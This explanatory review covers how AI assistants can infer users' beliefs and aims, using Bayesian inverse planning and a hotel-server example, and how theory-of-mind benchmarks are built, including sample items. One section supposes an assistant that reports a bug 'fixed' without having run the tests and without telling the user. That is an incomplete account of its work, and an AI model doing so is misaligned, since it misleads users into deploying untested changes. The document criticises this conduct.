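# Inferring a user's beliefs and intentions from the user's perspective: what AI assistants need and where current models fail

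## Why an assistant has to track what its user knows

An AI assistant and its user almost never have the same information. The assistant, a large language model connected to files, search and other software tools, may have read a server's logs and forty pages of documentation, while the user may have read none of that. The user has aims, worries and a history that they never mentioned in the chat. To be useful, the assistant has to work out what the user has seen, what they therefore believe, and what they want. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the general ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, aims and feelings to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. *Perspective-taking* is the narrower task of working out what another person can see, know or mean from their position.

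### A server that nobody restarted

Suppose a user runs a small hotel's booking site, and its pages have started to fail with a timeout error. The user raises the timeout in the server's configuration file from 30 seconds to 60, reloads the page and gets the same error. They try 90, then 120, then switch off a caching option. Finally they ask an assistant what the timeout should be. The assistant can read the server's log, which shows that the server last started on Monday, before any of the edits. The server reads its configuration only when it starts, so none of the edits has taken effect.

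The user *knows* what the file contains, what they changed in it and what the error message says. They don't know when the server last started. (Whether they know that it needs a restart at all is unclear. They may never have learned it, or they may think that saving the file triggers one.)

They also believe the server is running on the new values. This is a *false belief*, meaning one that doesn't match the facts, usually because the person missed an event. It is worse than a gap in their knowledge, because someone who wasn't sure the settings had taken effect would check. This user assumes they have, and so has concluded from the failed attempts that neither the timeout nor the cache is the problem.

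The user also *wants* the booking pages to work. They asked for a number, but no number will help. An *intention* here is what a person is trying to bring about, which can differ from what they literally ask for. It can also include conditions the request leaves out. For example, the user may not want a restart right away if a dozen guests are halfway through a booking.

*Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses nearly the same separation in symbols. The environment has a true state $s^*$, which the user can't see directly. The user receives only an observation, such as an error message. The user also has a declared goal $g$ and a belief $b$, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. Problems arise when the user gives the true state almost no probability, written $b(s^*) \ll 1$. In this model users choose the actions that look best given $b$, so a series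 of careful edits to a file is sensible if the user thinks the server is using that file. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the hotel case, a user keeps rechecking a configuration that is already correct, and the assistant should infer that the user suspects the configuration is wrong.

Their $g$ is only the declared goal, though. The wish to spare the guests would have to be part of what they call the user's profile (preferences and background knowledge), which the assistant also has to infer.

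### The gap runs both ways

*Information access*, meaning whether a given person saw, heard or received a given piece of information, has to be settled fact by fact, because neither the assistant nor the user is better informed about everything. In the setup used by Ruan and colleagues, the assistant monitors the exchange with a wider view than the user has, and the main thing hidden from it is the user's mind. In the hotel example, the assistant has the wider view of the log but of little else. The user knows, and nobody has told the assistant, that guests are booking right now, that a restart last month lost a day's reservations, and that only one colleague has the administrator password.

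*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents that act on their own initiative, describes how the user has to infer the agent's state, much as the agent has to infer the user's from words and behavior. The user can't see the agent's intermediate plans, unresolved tasks, memory conflicts or failed tool calls, and has to infer them from visible actions, logs, status signals and explanations. If the assistant had tried to open the log and failed, the user couldn't tell whether its advice was based on the log or on a guess.

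So each side also needs some idea of what information the other has. A *nested belief* is a belief about another person's belief, such as what the user thinks the assistant knows. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) uses $b^{u}$ for what a person $u$ believes about the world, $b^{u \to v}$ for what $u$ believes that $v$ believes, and so on. In the hotel example, suppose the user thinks the assistant has checked the log. If the assistant suggests 180 seconds without mentioning a restart, the user can reasonably conclude that the log contained nothing of interest, so the advice strengthens the false belief. Similarly, if the user thinks the assistant knows about the guests, the user won't mention them.

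When a nested belief is right on both sides, the two parties have *common ground*: information that both have and that both take each other to have. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, the usual reference for the idea, gloss it as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". Both parties having a fact isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with a woman who is coming to town. If she emails two friends separately, each has the news without knowing that the other has it. If she writes to both in one message, it is common ground between them. One standard definition, which the entry takes from the philosophers Bach and Harnish, has three levels: both believe the thing, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe *that*. (Some theorists want the levels to go on forever. The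 entry objects that an argument showing people are entitled to the next belief doesn't show that they have it.)

The assistant knows that the server last started on Monday, but it cannot assume the user does until it has told them. Once the user has understood and believed this, both can build on it.

People catch many of their misunderstandings during conversation. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a finding that speakers stop to repair something about once every 1.4 minutes, and argues that the misunderstandings with the worst consequences are those that neither party notices. Abbaschian also cites 2016 work by Corti and Gillespie in which people started fewer repairs when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. That work predates today's assistants, so the current size of the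 effect is unknown. But Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, also observe that when people use an assistant in the ordinary way, with one request and one answer, repair falls mainly on the person. This is a problem when only the assistant has the information that would reveal a mistake, because users can't repair a mistake they don't know they are making.

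### What each mistake costs

Misjudge what the user knows, and the explanation skips a step. The assistant replies that the edits did nothing because the process dates from Monday. For anyone with the log open and some experience of servers, that is a complete answer. This user has never heard that the server reads its file only at startup, and sees no connection between Monday and a timeout. (OpenAI's guidance on self-contained answers is relevant to this sort of reply.)

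If the assistant overlooks the user's false belief, it carries out a request based on a false premise. The user asks for 180 seconds, and the assistant writes 180 into the file. The error persists, so the user wrongly concludes that even three minutes isn't enough and starts to suspect the database. Meanwhile, the file fills up with experimental values that will all take effect at once the next time somebody restarts the machine.

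Ruan and colleagues give a more everyday example from their own tests, in which a language model wrote both the users and the situations. A Western cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, mistaking the paste for something like a stock cube. When it won't dissolve, the cook thinks it needs more heat or more stirring. InternLM-3, a small open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help the paste mix with the water, which might work chemically. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste is a dipping sauce.

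An assistant that loses track of who has which information asks questions the user can't answer, such as whether the running server is using the old configuration or the new one. The user will probably say "the new one" in good faith, and the mistake leaves the assistant worse off than before it asked. The assistant could have found the answer in the log. A better question would have been one the user could answer, such as whether the site can go down for a minute now or the restart should wait until tonight.

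### People find this hard too

The classic test of whether someone can represent a false belief is an experiment with children that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. A child sees a character put an object in one place and leave, and then sees the object moved to a second place. The child is asked where the character will look on returning. The correct answer is the original place. In the results reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed there in both of the stories they saw, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Bad memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object began in only about a fifth of their errors. A later version with two characters called Sally and Anne has become the standard one, and research on language models often refers to it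 by name.

A less famous part of the experiment is more directly relevant to assistants. Later in the stories, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Children who had understood the false belief correctly predicted 85% of the time that the character would send the friend to the original place and the rival to the other one, where the object actually was. The character would therefore tell the rival the truth by mistake. To predict this, the child has to combine what the character wants with what the character believes. Using only one of them gives the wrong answer, as it would with the hotel's user.

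Adults easily pass the usual form of the test, but their own knowledge can still interfere. The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of setting aside what you know when judging or addressing someone who knows less. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew the violin was now in the red container gave that container 34% on average, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had been moved.

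That result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments on the same story, most with much larger groups. They estimated the effect at $d = 0.20$, while the original figures imply $d = 0.47$ ($d$ is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations). In their largest experiment, with about 300 people per condition, the eleven-point gap shrank to between five and six points. They doubt that an effect of this size matters much in everyday life.

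The evidence for the broader bias is stronger. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, review studies in which people who had already seen a clear version of a picture overestimated how soon others would recognize a blurred one. They report that the curse of knowledge persists even when experimenters warn people about it and pay them to avoid it. The bias also runs in only one direction. In one study, children who had seen what was inside a toy overestimated how likely a puppet was to know, but children who hadn't seen inside did not overestimate the puppet's ignorance. The Party at risk of this error is therefore the one with the extra information, which in the hotel example, judging from the log, is the assistant.

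The curse of knowledge may explain part of the children's failure. A child can infer that Sally has a false belief without knowing where her chocolates went, as long as the child knows that Sally's mother hid them somewhere. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, a study from 2021, found that young children do as well as older ones on a task that doesn't require them to overcome the curse. So a wrong answer on the classic test can come from lacking the idea of a false belief, or from having the idea and being unable to ignore the true location. Language models give similar wrong answers, though the experiments with people don't show how a model arrives at them. Qian and colleagues use the term *perspective leakage* for cases where a model answers from the true state of affairs, which is available to it, when the question depends on another person's limited view. A correct answer about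 someone's view also doesn't guarantee correct behavior. The Director Task tests behavior by having a listener follow instructions from a person who can't see every object.

### When "the user" is a character in a story

Much of the research motivated by users' needs tests models on characters in invented scenarios instead. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) raises the concern that a model might fail to grasp a user's perspective, but tests models with stories in the Sally-and-Anne tradition. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey from the same year, found that story-based tests were still the most common kind. *UserHarness* is the most explicit about users, naming "the user" as its subject from the title onward, but its models reconstruct the beliefs of characters who aren't using an assistant, drawn from five sets of test scenarios.

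This matters because the story supplies facts that an assistant would have to infer. The story states that Sally left the room, but nothing in the hotel's chat states whether the user ever opened the log, so the assistant has to guess from the user's questions. Sally also has no beliefs about the model that is reading about her. The model can't mislead her or build common ground with her, and she will never act on its answer.

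Other studies put the model into an exchange, or at least show it one, but they differ in who the user is. In *Beyond Words*, the user is a synthetic person with a ten-turn history written by a language model. Poelitz and colleagues had real people solve a puzzle with a single model, GPT-4.1.

Some evidence suggests that doing better on story tests doesn't make a model better at working with users. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied four techniques that raise story-test scores to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B (one of the four to Llama only). The models then worked with simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a user, on mathematics, physics, coding and document editing. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement, and one lowered Llama's physics score by 6.55 points.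 GPT-4o did improve on counseling conversations, but when 100 paid participants talked with the models about their own problems, the gains were often too small for them to notice. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current assistants.

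## How a user's beliefs and aims can be inferred from what the user saw and did

An assistant can estimate what a user believes by working forward from what the user has seen or backward from what the user has done. Both methods assume that people see part of the world, form beliefs from it, and do what they think will get them what they want.

### From what the user sees to what the user does

Qian and colleagues, whose UserHarness turns this account into a procedure for language models, write it as a loop:

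$$E_t \to O_t \to B_t \to A_t \to E_{t+1}$$

At time $t$, the true state of the environment is $E_t$. The user observes part of it, $O_t$, forms beliefs $B_t$, and takes action $A_t$, which changes the environment for the next round. The user chooses the action based on a goal $G$ and those beliefs, so $A_t = \pi(G, B_t)$, where $\pi$ is the user's way of choosing. The formula doesn't include $E_t$ because the true state affects the user's choices only through what the user has observed.

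After the first edit at the hotel, for example, $E$ contains a file with a timeout of 60 seconds and a server still running on 30. The user observes the file and the error page, but not the server's internal settings. They conclude that the server is running on 60 and that 60 isn't enough. They want working pages, so they change the timeout to 90. Now the file contains 90, the server is still running on 30, and the loop starts again.

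Qian and colleagues also give rules for how observations change beliefs. The user's belief updates when they observe a change and stays the same when they don't. If a colleague restarts the server at midnight while the user is asleep, the user wakes up with the same belief about the server as before. A message updates only the beliefs of the people who receive it, so if the colleague emails the hotel's owner about the restart, the owner's belief changes but the user's doesn't.

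If a user and a colleague watch a server restart together on a video call, each learns of the restart and can also believe that the other saw it, which is a nested belief. If the user then hangs up and the colleague restarts the server again, the colleague knows about the second restart and knows that the user missed it.

Real people are messier than these rules. The user may receive an email and not read it, or read it and not believe it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use a softer version in which beliefs come in degrees:

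$$b_t(y) \propto P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\, b_{t-1}(y)$$

Here $y$ is one way the world might be, $x_t$ is where the person is, and $o_t$ is what they see from there. Each possibility becomes more or less credible depending on how well it predicted what the person saw. The model also includes a small chance that the person misses something in plain view.

These rules still don't account for the hotel user's false belief. Sally is wrong because something changed while she was away. The hotel server's settings never changed, but the user believes they did because they think saving the file changes them. An assistant therefore also needs some idea of how the user thinks the system works, which is the user's own version of the arrow from $A_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. This problem matters little in much of the psychological research behind this account, because the experiments use animated characters in mazes,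 where a step north moves the character north.

### Working backward from actions

Often the assistant can't tell what the user has seen, but it can see some of what they did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, connects the two:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

The last term, the *prior*, is how probable the belief was before the user did anything. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how probable these actions would be if the user held that belief. The assistant multiplies the two for each candidate belief and scales the results so they add up to 1 (the symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to").

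Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how a person with a given belief would act. That idea comes from research on how people understand each other's behavior. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treated this understanding as running a model of rational action in reverse. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) developed this into the best-known version, inverse planning, which works back from a person's actions to the goal they were planned to achieve.

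In one of the 2009 experiments, 16 people watched a dot move partway through a maze toward one of three marked places, then rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to one of the places. When the dot went around the wall anyway, people rated that place less likely, since a dot heading there would have used the gap. The formula gives the same answer without a special rule about gaps, because a dot with that goal is unlikely to go the long way round. The model allows for imperfect choices by assuming that the dot picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the action's expected value and $\beta$ measures how reliably the dot picks the best action.

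The 2009 model inferred only the dot's goals. It assumed that the dot could see the whole maze and therefore had no false beliefs about it.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption, as the 2011 paper had. In its main example, a hungry student leaves the office to find lunch. The student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that the student most wanted Mexican food and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though none appears in the scene.

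For a single action $A$, their model is:

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The letters differ from those of Qian and colleagues, but the structure is the same. $S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the person perceives, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are their beliefs before and after perceiving it ($B$ stands for both), and $D$ is what they desire. Read from right to left, the formula starts with a prior and then follows the arrows from the situation to the percept, from the percept to the new belief, and from belief and desire to the action. Belief comes between the percept and the action, so either can provide evidence about it. At the hotel, the assistant might learn that the user can't open the log, which makes it less likely that they know when the server last started. It might also notice three edits in a row, which suggest the same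 thing.

Baker and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the average ratings of 16 people across 73 food-truck scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what the student had believed. They also tested a version that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are, which is a formal model of perspective leakage. Its correlation was about zero for beliefs, as expected, but it also fell to 0.72 for wants. This suggests that an assistant that ignores what its user believes will also misjudge what the user wants.

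A simple rule based on the direction of the student's movement did about as well as the model on beliefs (0.77), though worse on wants (0.62), so the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason the way the model does. All the correlations also measure agreement with human observers, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no actual beliefs. The results are therefore good evidence about how people interpret behavior, but much weaker evidence about how often they interpret it correctly.

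An observer can also use the same method to learn about the world. In a second experiment, people couldn't see where three food carts were and had to work it out from the path of someone who could. The model again matched their judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.91. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles such cases by adding up the probabilities over all the states the world might have been in. This is useful for an assistant because the user sees things it can't. If the user knows that a restart would fix the pages but keeps putting it off, the assistant has some reason to suspect that something happening at the hotel makes it a bad time to restart.

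*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formulation to an assistant's user, with the conversation so far as the evidence, but uses it only as a conceptual description.

### The server example with numbers

Suppose the assistant can see the user's edits but doesn't know what the user makes of the failures. It considers two candidates. Either the user thinks the values in the file are wrong, or the user suspects that the server isn't using the file. Each starts at 0.5. Suppose also that a user who thinks the file is wrong edits it with probability 0.8 at each step, while a user who suspects the server does so with probability 0.2. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

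When the first edit arrives, the first candidate gets $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ and the second gets $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 0.80 and 0.20. Those are the starting values for the second edit, and so on:

| Edits so far | Odds | User thinks the file is wrong | User suspects the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
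| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The update is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. Each edit is four times as likely under the first belief as under the second (0.8 divided by 0.2), so each edit multiplies the odds in favor of the first belief by four. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares hypotheses about what someone is trying to do in an equivalent way, using logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition.

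The estimate can also fall. Suppose that after three edits the user asks how to find out when a server last started. Hardly anyone who blames the file would ask that. If the probability of asking is 0.01 for a user who blames the file and 0.30 for one who suspects the server, the odds that the user blames the file drop from 64 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.68.

The 0.98 is not very reliable, though. If the two kinds of user edit the file with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the assistant's estimate reaches only 0.77 after three edits. The calculation also assumes that each edit is a separate decision. A user who decided at the start to try 60, 90 and 120 in turn has made only one decision, so the assistant's estimate should stay closer to 0.80.

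A worse problem is a candidate that the assistant never considered. Only one colleague at the hotel has the administrator password, so the user may suspect the server, be unable to restart it, and keep editing the file because it is the only thing they can change. If such a user also edits with probability 0.8, and all three candidates start out equally likely, then after three edits "thinks the file is wrong" and "suspects the server but can't restart it" each have a probability of just under 0.50. More edits wouldn't separate them. Yet the first user needs to hear that the server reads the file only at startup, while the second needs to reach the colleague.

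The inference also needs likelihoods, which are the probabilities of each action under each hypothesis. Baker and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to the answers of the people in their experiments, which an assistant can't do in the middle of a chat. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model propose the hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods, then applies Bayes' rule explicitly. In its test case, a character called Carol infers Alice's tastes from what Alice chooses to eat. This approach seems sensible, but the result depends on the language model's estimates. A model that has read the log may find it hard to estimate what someone who hasn't read it would do, so its knowledge of the log could leak back into the inference through the likelihoods.

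### Why aims are harder

So far we have assumed that the user wants the booking pages to work. Without that assumption, very different combinations of belief and goal can lead to the same action.

Baker and colleagues' 2011 paper gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he might be almost sure that it's closed and want the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

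At the hotel, suppose the user raises the timeout and doesn't restart the server. They may believe that saving the file takes effect at once, or they may know that it takes effect only after a restart. They may want the pages working now, or they may want a longer timeout from tonight and no change before then. That makes four combinations, and suppose each starts at 0.25:

| What the user believes | What the user wants | Probability of editing without restarting | Probability of this combination after one such edit |
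|---|---|---|---|
| Saving takes effect at once | Working pages now | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Saving takes effect after a restart | Working pages now | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Saving takes effect at once | No change until tonight | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Saving takes effect after a restart | No change until tonight | 0.8 | 0.44 |

Adding the rows for each belief gives a probability of $0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50$ that the user thinks saving takes effect at once, the same as before the edit. The probability that they want working pages now is also unchanged. The edit is evidence only about how the belief and the goal are paired. The user is probably either mistaken and in a hurry, or well informed and preparing for tonight. More edits of the same kind would only push the other two rows toward zero.

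Evidence that is more likely under one of the two remaining pairs than the other helps distinguish them. The user reloads the booking page after editing the file, which someone preparing for tonight has little reason to do. If a mistaken user in a hurry reloads with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, one reload raises the probability of the first row from 0.44 to 0.88.

The assistant can also ask whether the user expected saving the file to fix the pages immediately. If the user says yes, the probability in the first row rises to 0.89, so an answer about the user's belief also settles most of the uncertainty about their goal.

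The assistant can also mention that the server last started on Monday and see how the user responds. The student's path was so revealing because the student learned something and then turned back. Similarly, the user's reply can help show which row of the table applies, since "I know, I'm restarting it tonight" fits a different row from "so it never read my changes?"

Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that infinitely many goals can explain any behavior, and that adding a stop for every detour can always make a complicated goal fit better than a simple one. They address this with a prior that favors simple goals. In their experiments, people more readily inferred that someone was making a deliberate stop when the detour was long, or when the same detour appeared on trips from different starting points.

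This works for goals that show up in what people do. The user's wish to spare guests who are halfway through a booking hasn't shown up yet. Editing a file affects no guests, so users will make the same edits whether or not they care about them. The edits are equally likely either way, so the probability that the user cares stays at its prior value. The wish starts to matter only when somebody proposes a restart, and by then an assistant with the right permissions may already have carried one out.

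*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences and beliefs together with biases, including giving in to immediate temptations. When false beliefs and biases are both possible, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences. A user who keeps putting off a restart may be protecting the guests, unaware that a restart is needed, or just procrastinating.

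Seeing more of a person's behavior doesn't always make their beliefs and aims easier to infer. In the 2017 study by Baker and colleagues, the character on the longest path checked all three food-cart locations and then doubled back. People were less sure how to interpret this path than a shorter one, because several arrangements of open and closed carts could explain the backtracking.

However, in both food-truck studies, the model matched people's judgments about desires better than their judgments about beliefs, and the 2011 paper argues that beliefs are often harder to infer from actions than desires. For example, an observer can tell that someone reaching for a glass wants a drink, but not what they think is in it.

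The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The students in those studies could want only three things, all known to the observers, while an assistant's user could want almost anything. Also, if the assistant knows what the user has seen, it can estimate the user's beliefs from that, but it has to infer an unmentioned goal from the user's actions or from background information it already has.

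### When the user thinks the assistant has run the tests

The same reasoning applies to what the user believes about the assistant. Suppose the hotel's user asks the assistant to fix a bug in the booking form. The site has automated tests that check whether bookings still go through. The assistant changes the code, doesn't run the tests, and reports that it has fixed the bug. The user replies, "Great, put it live."

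Working forward, the assistant knows that it didn't run the tests and that the one message the user received didn't mention them. By the rules above, the missing test run can't have changed the user's beliefs, because the user couldn't observe it. If the user assumed from the start that the assistant always tests its work, they still assume so.

Inferring the user's belief from their request gives a similar answer. Suppose a user who thinks the tests have passed would ask to go live with probability 0.9, and a user who knows nobody has run them would ask with probability 0.3. If the two beliefs were equally likely before the request, the request raises the probability that the user thinks the tests have passed to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75$.

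The user's nested belief here, $b^{u \to a}$ with $u$ for the user and $a$ for the assistant, is that the assistant knows the new code works. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tests whether language models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs, distinguishes four kinds of nested belief, according to whether the outer belief and the inner one are true or false. If the new code does work, the user is right about the code but still wrong that the assistant knows this, because the assistant has no test results.

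An assistant that checks only whether the user is right about the code could therefore find nothing to correct. It should probably run the tests before going live, but it should also tell the user that it hadn't run them when it reported the fix. Otherwise the user will read "fixed" as "tested" next time too. Telling the user would be worthwhile even if the probability were well below 0.75, because one extra sentence does far less harm than a booking form that stops taking bookings.

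## How tests of perspective-taking are built

To check whether a model infers a user's beliefs correctly, a researcher has to know what the user believes. A real user's beliefs are as hidden from the researcher as they are from the assistant, so most tests use invented people, whose beliefs follow from what the test's writer lets them see.

Nearly all test writers use the same design. Something changes, the writer decides who perceives the change, and the model is then asked a question whose answer depends on whether it goes by the true state or the person's belief. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes two requirements for such questions from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. First, the person's belief must differ from the respondent's own. If both think the remote control is on the sofa, the answer "on the sofa" could be a report of either belief. Second, the respondent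 must not be able to find the answer by a simpler process, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the text.

### One item in four versions

Suppose that Marta, the receptionist at the hotel, puts the master key in the blue drawer and goes to lunch. Her colleague Tomas then moves the key to the red tin. Small changes to the story and the question give four versions:

| Version | What Marta sees | Question | Correct answer |
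|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nothing, because she is at lunch | Where does Marta think the key is? | Blue drawer |
| True-belief control | She comes back early and watches Tomas move the key | Where does Marta think the key is? | Red tin |
| Nested belief | She watches through a window, and Tomas doesn't notice her | Where does Tomas think Marta thinks the key is? | Blue drawer |
| Action | Nothing, and she comes back needing the key | Where will Marta look first? | Blue drawer |

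In the nested version, Marta has to see through the window that the key has moved. If she had been at lunch instead, the correct answer would still be the blue drawer, but a model could get there by reporting her own belief and ignoring Tomas. When she sees the move, her own belief that the key is in the tin is correct, and Tomas is wrong about what she believes.

The control is important because a model that always names the place where the key started gets the other three versions right and fails only the control. A model that always names the key's current place passes only the control, and one that guesses at random between the two places gets all four versions right one time in sixteen.

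### From moved objects to whole conversations

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) automated this recipe to make a test called ToMi. A program picks two characters, a room, an object and two containers, then shuffles the order of events. Sally ends up with a false belief if she leaves before Anne moves the object, and a true one if she leaves afterward. In longer stories she may come back or walk into a different room. The program tracks every character's beliefs as it writes, which provides the correct answers. It discards surplus stories to leave equal numbers with true beliefs, false beliefs and false nested beliefs. It also adds distractions, such as a third character who comes and goes, or a remark that somebody dislikes an object.

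Kim and colleagues count about 6,000 questions in ToMi, six per story. Scoring is easy because each answer is the name of a container. But the stories are so regular that Qian and colleagues answered every question in their ToMi test set with fixed rules and no language model.

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, also object that ToMi often leaves unclear what each character can perceive, and that a model may fail because it loses track of the rooms and containers. Their test, BigToM, has shorter stories on more varied subjects. Each story follows a template with slots for what a character wants, perceives and believes, what then changes, whether the character notices, and what the character does next. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for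 a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk.

Leaving out or swapping sentences turns each of the 200 templates into 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 items with two answer options each. The versions test different inferences between perception, belief and action. A model may have to infer Noor's belief from whether she saw the swap, or predict what she will do. It may also have to infer a belief from an action. In another story, an octopus opens an oyster, revealing no pearl, and a diver called Mei then goes down to collect the oyster. The correct answer is that she still expects a pearl.

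Neither test covers deeply nested beliefs, but *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does. Each of its stories has five characters and five questions, which range from where an object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. The stories average 26 lines and seven containers, compared with about nine lines and two containers in ToMi. The model chooses its answers from a list of options.

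Half of the Hi-ToM stories also include deceptive messages. In one, five people leave a workshop one at a time, some moving a pear before they go. Aiden then publicly and falsely claims that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under the test's rules, which accompany every story, listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, since that speaker may have seen more. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she believes him. Isabella left last, so she doesn't. Without such a rule, there would be no definite answer about what each listener believes, but real people use many other reasons to decide whom to trust, and a model can apply the rule perfectly without having learned any of them.

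All these stories either state what people want or ask questions that don't depend on it. *MMToM-QA* (2024) also tests whether a model can infer goals. It has 600 questions about goals and beliefs, based on 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects in a simulated home and on text descriptions of the scene and the person's actions. The model picks the statement that is more likely to be true. A typical belief question starts from the assumption that Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine. Given that goal, her walking past the fridge is evidence that she thinks there is no wine in it.

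*MuMA-ToM* (2024) uses the same device for two people who may be helping or hindering each other. Its questions cover a person's beliefs, their social aim, and what they believe about the other person's goal. In one example, John asks where the beer is and Mary answers. Her answer alone doesn't show what she believes, since she might be misleading him, so the question supposes that she wants to hinder him. Another question supposes that Jessica knows where something is, so that one can infer she is trying to hinder. The test has a balance of true and false beliefs among its correct answers and comes with 1,030 further videos, labeled with actions and goals, for training.

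An assistant is given no such suppositions about its user. Qian and colleagues used only text when they ran language models on both tests in 2026, and the text descriptions also supply some information that a model would otherwise have to perceive for itself.

FANToM, a test by Kim and colleagues, uses conversations instead of stories. They argue that stories often give away the answer, for example by stating that Carlos didn't see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is. In a conversation, people can leave and come back, missing what is said while they are away. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote small talk among up to five people at a time, with reasons for leaving drawn from a list of 64, such as a pet needing attention. GPT-4 then picked out what the absent person had missed and wrote questions about it. Paid workers checked the results, and the researchers removed the roughly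 8.6% of question sets marked as wrong. That left 256 conversations, averaging about 25 turns, and around 10,000 questions.

In one conversation, Kailey goes for coffee, and Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole exchange and answers six types of question about that one fact:

| Question | Form of answer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text | An answer closer in meaning to "Kailey doesn't know" than to "a golden retriever" |
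| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Two options | "Kailey doesn't know" |
| Who knows the answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | List | Linda, David and Sally, and nobody else |
| Does this person know the answer to that question? | Yes or no, for each person | The right answer for every person |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | List | Linda, David and Sally, and nobody else |
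| Does this person know that Linda has a golden retriever? | Yes or no, for each person | The right answer for every person |

The last two types give the model the fact, so it only has to work out who heard it, while the two before them require it to find the fact first. To score free-text answers, Kim and colleagues compare numerical representations of the sentences' meanings. They then check how many words the answer shares with the correct one, because the representation of a nonsensical answer can be closer to that of the correct answer by chance.

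### Guarding against lucky answers

In BigToM, a correct answer to a false-belief question counts only if the model also gets the true-belief version of the same story right. The two versions have opposite correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both fails under this rule, even if it scores well on the false-belief items alone. When GPT-4's March 2023 version had to infer beliefs from actions, with the character's original belief stated in the story, it answered 62% of the true-belief items and 77% of the false-belief items correctly, but got both right for only 40% of the stories. It therefore got exactly one version right for about 59% of the stories ($62 + 77 - 2 \times 40 = 59$), which means it gave the same answer in those stories whatever the character did.

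BigToM has another kind of control, in which an irrelevant event replaces the important change. For example, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the latte. This control catches models that assume any event a character misses leaves them with a false belief.

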